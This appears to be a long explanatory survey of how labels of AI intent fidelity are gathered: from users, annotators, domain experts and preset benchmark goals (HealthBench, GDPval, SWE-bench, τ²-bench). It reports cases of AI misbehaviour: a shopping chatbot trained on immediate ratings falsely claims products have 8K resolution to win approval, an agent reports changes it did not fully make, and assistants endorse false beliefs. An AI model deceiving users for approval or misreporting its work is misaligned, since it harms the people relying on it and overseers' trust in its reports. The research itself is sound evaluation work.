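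Some of the mismatch also comes from the scale, as one person's "satisfied" is another's "highly satisfied". To allow for this, Chu and colleagues checked whether annotators could tell which of two dialogues the same user had graded higher. They could about 71% of the time, both before and after discussion. How strict or lenient a user is does not affect this test, so the annotators were missing something about the dialogues themselves.

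When the annotators split two to one on the full scale, the user gave the same grade as the lone dissenter in 37% of dialogues and a grade that no annotator had chosen in another 15%. When the grades are reduced to satisfied or dissatisfied, the user agreed with the dissenter in 36% of splits, so a majority vote would mislabel those dialogues. The user disagreed with only about 9% of unanimous verdicts.

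Chu and colleagues then looked at the 33 dialogues where the user's and the annotators' grades differed by two or more. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied than the annotators. The most common complaint was that a response was too short to be useful (eight dialogues), while three users found a response too long. Two complained that the agent was slow, which an annotator reading a finished transcript has little reason to notice. Eight users gave no reason. The sample is small, but it suggests that annotators are more likely to miss a user's disappointment than to see disappointment where there was none, which matters for a monitor.

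In the same study, Chu and colleagues also tried to predict which of two dialogues a user was satisfied with, using only grades for the individual turns. The median of the user's own turn grades predicted the right dialogue 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the median of the annotators' grades and 50% for guessing.

This is one study of people at a university, and its agents were human. Satisfaction also includes things other than intent fidelity, such as speed, and differs from task success. The users' grades surely contain some noise. One user gave a dialogue a high grade while making the same criticisms as the annotators who had graded it low. But such noise would not produce an 86% result from the users' own turn grades.

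### Guessing at emotions

Inferring another person's state of mind from text is also difficult outside search. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users in the United States to share their own posts and mark the emotions each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". This gave 729 posts with first-party labels. Six annotators and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the annotators shared the poster's age group, gender and racial group, and the other three differed from the poster on at least two of these.

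Across both people and models, kappa between the majority verdicts and the authors' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models agreed more closely with the authors on most emotions.

| Labeller | Emotions it named that the author had marked | Emotions the author had marked that it named |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 38% | 29% |
| Annotators different from the author | 36% | 24% |
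| Language models | 38% | 50% |

These are averages across emotions. The models did better because they named more of the emotions that authors had marked, with no loss of precision. Similar annotators did slightly but statistically significantly better than dissimilar ones, though even the similar ones missed most of what the authors reported. Matching annotators to users by background would probably help a little with intent as well, but the annotator still wouldn't know about the nine days without heating if the tenant had left that out of her draft.

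The first-party labels also have a weakness, because some posts were up to a year old and their writers may have been reconstructing how they had felt. The fine distinctions among 28 categories also lower the match. Fewer and clearer options might produce better figures, as merging the top two grades did for Chu and colleagues.

### When a satisfied user has been misled

The user knows best what she wanted, but she may misjudge whether a response will deliver it. If the assistant tells the tenant that it has kept all her key points, she may believe it, press thumbs-up and send the email, and only discover that the deadline is missing when nobody comes by Friday.

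Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on immediate ratings makes this kind of error worse. In a simplified form of their notation, a rating given straight after a conversation reflects

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)]$$

where $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the user if the world is in state $s$, and $b$ is what she believes about the world after the conversation. The assistant can raise this value by giving a better answer, or by changing $b$ so that the user expects more than she will get. Training rewards both. Liang and colleagues propose getting feedback after a simulated outcome, which replaces $b$ with a distribution $P$ taken from a model of the world:

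$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

If the world model never sees the assistant's sales pitch, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. The simulated outcome can be wrong, but the assistant's words don't influence the error.

They tested the method with chatbots that advised shoppers. Each chatbot could see a table of three products' features that the shopper could not see. A purchase scored −1 if the product failed the shopper's requirement. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0. One version of the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback. A larger language model played the shopper in both cases.

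As training on immediate feedback went on, simulated satisfaction rose and the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the products had. The chatbot trained on hindsight said so, but the one trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them had it.

Liang and colleagues then ran the experiment with 200 people, 100 for each chatbot. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

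| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users gave the two chatbots similar immediate ratings, although one of them left most buyers with something they wanted to return. The ratings correlated significantly with the value of the decision in the second group but not in the first. So an immediate rating can be a good label when the assistant is honest, but become unreliable once training has taught the assistant to please. A developer who validated thumbs-up data on an early model could not assume that it would stay valid for later ones.

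The experiment was designed to make deception easy by hiding the facts from the shopper. Participants were given a requirement to shop for, which made them closer to the crowdworkers who play the user than to real customers. They also weren't spending their own money, and real shoppers might check a product page before spending theirs. The result is best read as proof that immediate approval can fail badly, and is only weak evidence of how often it does.

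### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated pipeline to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, take over her moral judgments, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, potential for false beliefs, appeared at a severe level in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

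In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This held for false beliefs, moral judgments and actions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term preference may conflict with users' long-term interests, but they allow that people may simply want to defer to an assistant.

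A thumbs-up in such a conversation may still correctly label what the user wanted at that moment. Some users repeatedly asked for exact wording to send to a romantic partner and answered with remarks like "perfect" when the assistant supplied it. Under the rules in *WildFeedback*, both this praise and a user's acting on the advice would count as satisfaction.

In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that the assistant drafted or coached, and many regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their own intuition. For those users, the response met their immediate desire but not their unstated standard that the message should sound like them. The thumbs-up and the later regret are both first-party labels, and they conflict. The regret is usually the better guide to intent fidelity, because by then the user has seen the message's effect. But someone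 may regret a faithful message only because the reply was unkind.

Hindsight feedback corrects a label only if the outcome shows the user that something went wrong, though. In another group of about 50 cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the assistant had endorsed, and had acted on them. Some lost money or ended relationships, but most of the group went on believing. If the service had asked these users for a second rating a month later, many would presumably have approved again.

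These cases show that approval and harm can occur together, but not how often. The pipeline could find regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation, and a user who regrets a message may never say so there. The higher approval rates are also only correlational. People who bring personal troubles to an assistant may be more likely to press thumbs-up than people fixing a spreadsheet, whatever the response.

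### Who leaves feedback

Optional feedback comes only from users who choose to give it, so the share of thumbs-up can differ from the share of satisfied users. Suppose 80% of responses satisfy the user. If satisfied users press a button 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 3% of the time, only 57% of the clicks will be thumbs-up. If those rates are swapped, 92% will be.

A developer could still compare two versions of an assistant if a bias of this kind stayed steady, but the mix of people who respond can change. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They could not say why, but one explanation they offer is that different users had started giving feedback.

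Labels inferred from a user's next message don't require anyone to press a button, but they also have gaps. According to Solveo, the ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts, users who had opted out of training, people who weren't logged in, anyone under 18 and deleted conversations. When a user in the sample left after a response, there was no next message from which to infer a label.

The meaning of that silence depends on the task. Chu and colleagues found that satisfied users' dialogues averaged 3.15 agent turns, against 2.62 for dissatisfied users, so stopping early was a mild sign of dissatisfaction. The tenant, by contrast, would probably copy the shortened email and leave if it was right, and stay to ask for changes if it was wrong.

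Developers can reduce these problems by asking a random sample of users for a rating, then asking again once the outcome is likely to be known, which for the landlord email would be the following week. Many users would ignore the request, but the developer would know how many did and what those users had asked the assistant to do.

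## Labels from domain experts

Users miss some errors even with hindsight. Suppose the tenant asks an assistant whether she may pay for the heating repair herself and deduct the cost from her rent. If the answer is wrong, she may act on it and learn of the mistake only when the landlord demands the money. A housing lawyer would probably spot the mistake at once.

The lawyer also knows what people in the tenant's position usually need. She would expect an email about a repair to set a date, so she would quickly notice that the shortened version has lost its deadline. A hired annotator might think it reads well and move on.

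The lawyer's judgment is still a third-party label. She couldn't tell from the draft that the tenant hopes to renew the lease next month and would rather keep things friendly. Experts may also hold a response to the standards of their profession when the user only wanted something quick.

### Physicians judging health advice

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well models answer health questions, using criteria that doctors wrote. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion might require, for example, that the response tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a response can lose points for harmful content. GPT-4.1 then checks which criteria the response meets.

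The points reflect the physicians' view of what matters most to the user. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another and does not tie its criteria to medical evidence.

OpenAI also had physicians make the same decisions as the model grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician saw a conversation, a response and one criterion, and marked the criterion as met or not met. The judgments cover 34 criteria that many conversations share, so they don't show how far physicians would agree on the thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

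In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians judged the same item. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases, even though each judgment was a yes-or-no answer about a single criterion, so raw agreement was about 77.5%. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so much of that agreement could arise by chance, and pooling all the judgments gives a kappa of only about 0.4.

Differences in physicians' strictness explain very little of the disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that specialists were more consistent within their own field, but this was a weak test because they had to infer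 each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

Missing information is a more promising explanation. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

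Physicians were no more likely to disagree when medicine had no clear answer, presumably because they can still agree that a response handled an open question well. But if a user asks about a rash without saying how long she has had it, each physician has to fill in the missing details, and they may imagine different patients. Expertise does not remove this difficulty, which annotators also face with the landlord email.

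Some of the gap may come from the criteria themselves. Physicians disagreed most on the group of criteria about seeking context (30.0% of cases), and those criteria probably apply more often to conversations with missing information. The tags also account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

OpenAI compared the model grader with physicians using macro F1, a score that averages how well a grader identifies the criteria a response meets and how well it identifies the criteria the response doesn't meet. A grader that marked everything as met would match 77% of the physicians' labels but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

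GPT-4.1's labels are therefore about as close to a physician's as another physician's would be. But we can't tell from this whether GPT-4.1 is right when two physicians disagree. Any verdict in those cases matches one physician and contradicts the other, so even a perfect grader could match only about 89% of their labels.

HealthBench is also becoming less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight recent models on it and found that their scores barely differed. Its successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), contains 525 cases from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, again with criteria developed by physicians. Physicians should have to guess less about what the user wants in these cases, because they probably understand what another clinician wants better than what a worried patient wants.

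Nie and colleagues sorted the new benchmark's criteria by subject. The ten best models did worst on gathering information and asking for clarification, with a median pass rate of 66.1%, compared with 79.7% for adapting to the user's context and resources. Models seem weakest at finding out what the user has left unsaid. However, physicians agreed least about a similar group of criteria in the original benchmark, so this result deserves more caution than the others.

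### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects tasks from 44 occupations. A client may want a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing, whereas a health question usually calls for a few paragraphs. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who based the tasks on work they had done and supplied a finished version of each. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public.

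Other professionals from the same occupation judged the work on the public tasks. They saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked, explaining their choices. For the main results, OpenAI took three outputs from each model for each task and had three people compare each output with the human version. The comparison was not perfectly blind, since Grok's outputs sometimes included its name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

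Patwardhan and colleagues record each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$ is

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time on this measure. OpenAI trained an automated grader to imitate the experts, and it agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

Two graders get half credit when only one of them calls a tie, so these figures are not quite raw agreement. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The experts are 20.8 points above that baseline and the automated grader is 15.7 points above it, so the gap between them is proportionally wider than the headline figures suggest. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, the kappas would be about 0.42 for the experts and 0.31 for the automated grader.

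Agreement was highest for the weakest models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to those models' work being easier to tell apart from an expert's. Agreement would also be higher by chance when one side wins most comparisons. GPT-4o beat the human in only 12.5% of comparisons, and two graders who each picked the model at random that often would agree 78% of the time. Models can also agree with one another without agreeing with experts. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three model judges gave matching verdicts on 72% to 77% of GDPval comparisons.

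A response can lose a comparison and still be usable to the client. OpenAI took a sample of tasks where GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked other experts to rate its work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. Most of the rest rated the work as acceptable but weaker. If a developer labelled every loss as a failure to serve the user's intent, roughly 70% of those labels would apply to work that another expert considered usable.

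When experts preferred the human's work to the model's, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. Several models ignored reference data or did not supply a promised file. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting.

GDPval also gives its graders more context than most requests contain. They rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. When OpenAI cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data and how to format the result, GPT-5's work got worse. Experts judging responses to such prompts would also have to guess more about what the user wanted, so they would probably agree less than 71% of the time.

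### Maintainers deciding whether to merge code

A maintainer decides which changes enter an open-source project and then has to maintain the resulting code, so her label is closer to a first-party label than the physicians' and other professionals' labels are.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 Python projects. A model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) for each issue, and automatic tests check it. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether maintainers would accept the patches that passed. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, who reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

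The maintainers saw each patch on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, although they may sometimes have guessed.

Hiding the author matters because reviewers hold AI-written code to a different standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about code that had already passed its automatic checks. For all eight types of change, they were less willing to accept AI-written code than human-written code without further explanation. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 reviewers rated the AI version lower than the human version and 21 rated it higher.

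To measure how often maintainers reject good code, METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

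Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept a share $a$ of a model's patches and mistakenly accept a share $b$ of the bad ones, the share of good patches is

$$q = \frac{a - b}{0.68 - b}$$

When $a$ is 0.34, $q$ is 50% if $b$ is zero but 41% if the reviewers accept one bad patch in ten. METR's adjustment may therefore slightly overstate the models' scores. The small sample of human patches creates a larger uncertainty. With only 47 of them, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

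The 68% is also hard to interpret as a measure of inconsistency. A project's standards may have risen since it merged the code, in which case rejecting it now would be reasonable. But some maintainers may have accepted code because they recognised it from their own project. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the study can't show how often maintainers agree with each other.

The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being ready to merge. The human patches averaged about 90%, even though the maintainers rejected a third of them. Many of those rejections must have been about finishing touches. METR repeated its analysis, counting any patch rated above 80% as a success, and found a similar gap between the models and the tests.

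Some rejected AI patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The issue rarely states those conventions, just as the tenant did not say she wanted the email to sound like her. A maintainer knows the conventions, but an outside programmer might not.

The results don't establish a limit on what models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the patch. Newer models would probably also do better.

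A maintainer's approval can also be wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster and maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, but nine had no significant effect or made the software slower. Maintainers are well placed to judge whether a change suits their project, but they can't tell how fast it runs by reading it.

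### How developers screened SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is named after an earlier round of labelling, in which experts judged the tasks instead of the responses. The original SWE-bench contained many issues that were too vague to solve or whose tests rejected valid solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 of its tasks.

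Each developer first had to pass a test on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then judged each task separately, scoring the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant a severe problem. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three scores, so a 2 or 3 from one developer was enough to remove a task. This makes sense when tasks are plentiful, because losing a usable task then does less harm than leaving a broken one in the benchmark.

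Under this rule, 38.3% of tasks had an unclear issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the tasks overall, then chose the final 500 from the rest. These rates don't measure how often a typical developer found fault. For unclear issues, each developer would have flagged 38.3% of tasks if all three always agreed, but only about 13% on average if no two ever flagged the same task.

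The screening still missed many flawed tasks. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

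All three original developers had accepted each of those 82 tasks. In one of them, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue. Someone who has seen the original fix could easily overlook this, because the fix contains a function with that name. The problem is much easier to see with a sensible solution that failed the tests, but few such solutions were available in 2024.

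OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, so high scores partly reflected what the models had seen in training. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken.

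### When every expert is competent

Experienced physicians disagree with each other at a similar rate to hired annotators, though carelessness is less likely to be the reason. Some of their disagreements are about borderline responses, where either label is defensible. Others arise because the physicians filled in missing details differently, and each label may be correct for the patient that physician had in mind.

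Experts can also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline diagnosis, they repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench's data judged the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the physicians' disagreement would remain if they judged the cases again.

These causes call for different remedies. More experts per item would help if their verdicts vary from day to day, and graded scores such as METR's estimates of progress suit borderline work. If the request is missing information, asking the user would be better. For example, the tenant could quickly say how firm the email should be, while the lawyer and a colleague might debate it at length.

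Expert time is expensive, so most projects can't afford many labels per item. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average review of a GDPval deliverable at 109 minutes, or $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks make 1,980 comparisons per model. If each took 109 minutes, testing one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. Ranking several outputs together would save time, but professionals this experienced earn more than the median wage.

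This expense helps explain why HealthBench usually has two physicians per case and METR had one maintainer per patch. When two physicians disagree, there is no majority to settle the label.

To save money, experts can review only suspicious cases. For its review of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automatic filter to pick out 286 of the 731 tasks, then had five engineers review each of those. They judged 249 to be broken. The engineers did not review the other 445 tasks, so the count excludes any broken tasks that the filter missed.

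## Labels from tasks whose goal is fixed in advance

A researcher can avoid guessing what a user wanted by choosing the goal before the conversation starts. The researcher writes down the goal and what should be true at the end if it is met. A paid person or a simulated user (a language model playing the part) then pursues that goal with an AI agent, and a program checks the result. For the landlord email, the researcher might decide that the tenant wants a shorter email that still asks for a repair by Friday. The program would then count the words and search for "Friday".

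The method works best when completing the task changes a record that a program can check, such as an order or a flight booking. Many of the best-known examples therefore come from customer service.

### One task in τ²-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. It extends τ-bench, an earlier benchmark from the software company Sierra. The shop has a made-up database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and 13 tools for reading or changing the database.

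In one shop task, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to know how many T-shirt options there are. He also wants all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, v-neck, polyester shirt. The simulated customer's instructions contain this goal but the agent's do not, so the agent has to learn it from the conversation.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, describe an agent's attempt at a customer-service task. The agent confirmed the customer's identity from his name and zip code, listed the options and reported that it had made both changes. The simulated customer ended the conversation satisfied. A program then compared the database with the one a correct agent would have left. One pending order that should have changed had not, so the label was 0, even though 12 of the agent's 13 tool calls were correct.

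The airline checks use no language model. In the shop tasks, a model also checks some statements about the conversation, but it can only turn a pass into a fail. It did so in 4.5% of the cases where this check applied.

Barres and colleagues build the phone company's tasks from small parts. One part turns on airplane mode on the customer's phone, lists the step that fixes it, and tests whether the phone has service at the end. Software confirms that the listed steps solve the task and that the problem remains until all of them are complete. This rules out many possible mistakes in the answer key.

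### How a preset label can be wrong

In the shop and airline tasks, people had to decide what the correct final database was, and they made mistakes. Princeton's *Benchmark* page reports known faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy did not allow it to cancel. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, a later version, corrects wrong answers and ambiguous instructions in all three domains.

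An agent can also pass a task without helping the customer. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, for example, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that such an agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks.

These labels depend on what the company allows as well as what the customer wants. In one benchmark, an airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but Claude Opus 4.5 found that customers could move to a different cabin class and then change the flight. Anthropic reports that such workarounds lowered the model's score, because the benchmark's expected answer was a refusal. The failing grade was wrong as a label for the customer's intent, though it may have been right for the airline's.

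Some tasks fail because the simulated customer makes a mistake. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations. The simulated customer made an error that prevented success in 12% of shop conversations, 13% of airline conversations and 6% of phone company conversations. The agent, GPT-4.1, failed 26% of the shop tasks, 44% of the airline tasks and 66% of the phone company tasks. If the error rates held across all the tasks, the simulated customer's errors could account for nearly half of the shop failures but fewer than one in ten of the phone company failures.

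A simulated customer may be too easy to serve even if it makes no mistakes. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) hired 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent passed 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed terse fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three.

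An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the simulator, and the success rate on shop tasks moved from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the goals and checks were the same. An agent that struggles to understand how some people write could therefore score well in a test with one simulated customer.

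### Satisfaction and success in GAUGE

Developers often compare versions of an agent by having simulated customers talk to each one, then having a model score the transcripts. Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon tested whether such scores match the checks built into the benchmark τ²-bench. They ran 25 agent configurations, using models from six developers, on the benchmark's shop and airline tasks, which produced about 3,700 transcripts.

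They also had three people rate each transcript in a separate sample of 150 on a scale of 1 to 7. The raters saw only the messages a customer would see, and did not know which agent had written them or whether it had succeeded. One model judge was given the same kind of evidence and played an ordinary shopper. Another was given the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and scored how well the agent had followed the policy and resolved the task.

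The panel members agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79. They rated 40 conversations as satisfying (5 or higher), but 23 of those (57.5%) had failed the task. The failure rate across all 150 conversations was almost the same, at 57.3%, so the panel's approval did not indicate whether the customer had got what he wanted.

| Rater | Transcripts | Failures among those rated 5 or higher | Failures among all | AUC |
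|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three people | Sample of 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Model judge shown only the messages | Main set | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Model judge shown the goal and tool calls | Main set | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge that saw the goal and tool calls was clearly better than guessing, and the conversations it accepted failed half as often as the average. It still missed some failures, including the T-shirt conversation, which it and the judge playing a shopper both scored 7 out of 7. The panel's average for that conversation was 5.5.

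The goal-aware judge was much better at ranking agents than at labelling single conversations. Its ranking of the 25 configurations correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by tasks completed. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher less than 1% of the time. For closer pairs, like the versions developers often have to choose between, it ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time (27 of 87).

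However, the 95% confidence interval for the 31% runs from 11.6% to 50.0%. Each agent's success rate also had a standard error of about 3 to 6 points, so a gap of less than 10 points could easily be noise, and the judge may have been right about which agent was better in some of those 27 pairs. Averaging the scores of four model judges didn't help, as the worse agent still scored higher in 27 pairs.

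### How much of the gap is real

The panel and the goal-aware judge look very different in the table partly because they rated different conversations. The main set includes agents that completed 28% of their tasks and agents that completed 87%, so a judge can do well there by recognising a weak agent. The panel's transcripts appear to come from a separate experiment with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under 12 settings. Four settings were designed to weaken the model, for example by cutting the conversation short.

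Bodhwani and colleagues also report that the goal-aware judge accepted 63 conversations from the panel's sample, of which 30 (47.6%) had failed. The failure rate across the whole sample was 57.3%. The judge's rate is better than the panel's 57.5%, but the numbers are too small to establish a difference. Access to the goal and tool calls probably helps, though much less on these transcripts than the 20.0% suggests.

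The panel's 57.5% is also imprecise. It rests on 40 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%, and satisfaction may carry some information about success. The crippled agents probably weakened the link between satisfaction and success further. One of them could take only six steps and never completed a task, yet the panel rated it 4.64 on average, higher than seven of the eight working versions. Its transcripts read as helpful until they stopped, but a real customer would notice that the agent had stopped before doing anything.

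The instructions also made a gap more likely. Bodhwani and colleagues told the panel to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics" and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. A rater who followed those instructions would be right to give a high score to an agent that was pleasant but failed. The result does not show that people cannot judge success when asked to.

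Zhou and colleagues did ask participants about success, and the participants knew the goal because they were playing the customer. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and at most 67% of those that passed to be fully successful. Their verdicts therefore predicted the result of the database check no better than the panel's ratings did. Errors in τ-bench's answer keys may explain some of these disagreements. Others come from correct refusals. When participants reported that a policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this clearly, the conversation passed the database check 81% of the time.

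The goals in both studies were invented, so the panel's ratings are third-party labels. A real customer in Yusuf Rossi's position would discover the mistake when the wrong T-shirt arrived, but nobody on the panel was expecting a purple one. We therefore can't use the ratings to determine how well first-party satisfaction tracks success. Bodhwani and colleagues found some related evidence in a separate set of mathematics tutoring conversations, where 12 of the 31 conversations that people had rated at least 8 out of 10 were wrong. In one that was rated 10 out of 10, the tutor worked out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. Without the error rate for all the tutoring conversations, we can't tell whether high ratings were any guide to correctness.

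A pleasant transcript is probably weak evidence that the agent succeeded, so annotators labelling for intent fidelity need to see what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

### Testing consistency without labelling responses

Fixing the intent in advance also lets researchers test a model without judging whether any response succeeded. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, which Kunievsky and Evans presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, does this with a consistency test that checks whether a model's answers change with the intent but not with the wording.

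To measure how close a model comes to this, let $v$ be a numerical answer, scaled so that its total variance is 1, $I$ the intent and $p$ the wording of the prompt. Then

$$1 = \mathrm{Var}_I\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I]\big) + \mathbb{E}_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p])\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big]$$

The first term is the variance due to intent, the second is the variance due to wording, and the third is the variance between answers to an identical prompt. Suppose a model estimates how long two drives will take. Under one wording, it always answers one hour for the short drive and three hours for the long one. Under another, it always answers two and four. The average answers for the two drives are 1.5 and 3.5 hours, so the variance due to intent is 1. The wording adds 0.25. Intent therefore accounts for 80% of the variance and wording for 20%.

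Kunievsky and Evans wrote 24 estimation tasks on subjects such as travel, personal finance and health, with 12 intents for each. To get 10 wordings of each task, they translated prompts through a chain of languages and back into English. They collected 25 answers to each prompt from each of five models. Intent explained about 20% of the variation in answers for the two smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50% for the three larger ones, with 12 to 70 billion. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

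The method still depends on judging whether two prompts have the same intent. GPT-4.1 filtered the rewordings, and human evaluators found that they mostly kept the meaning. The bigger limitation is that differences in intent are explicit in the prompts. A change of intent might be a different income in a tax question, so a model can do well by reading the number correctly. The tasks are useful for measuring whether a model can ignore irrelevant wording, but they provide little evidence of whether it can infer something the user left out. Researchers can come closer to testing that by removing one element from a complete prompt, since they then know exactly what is missing.

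### What a preset goal leaves out

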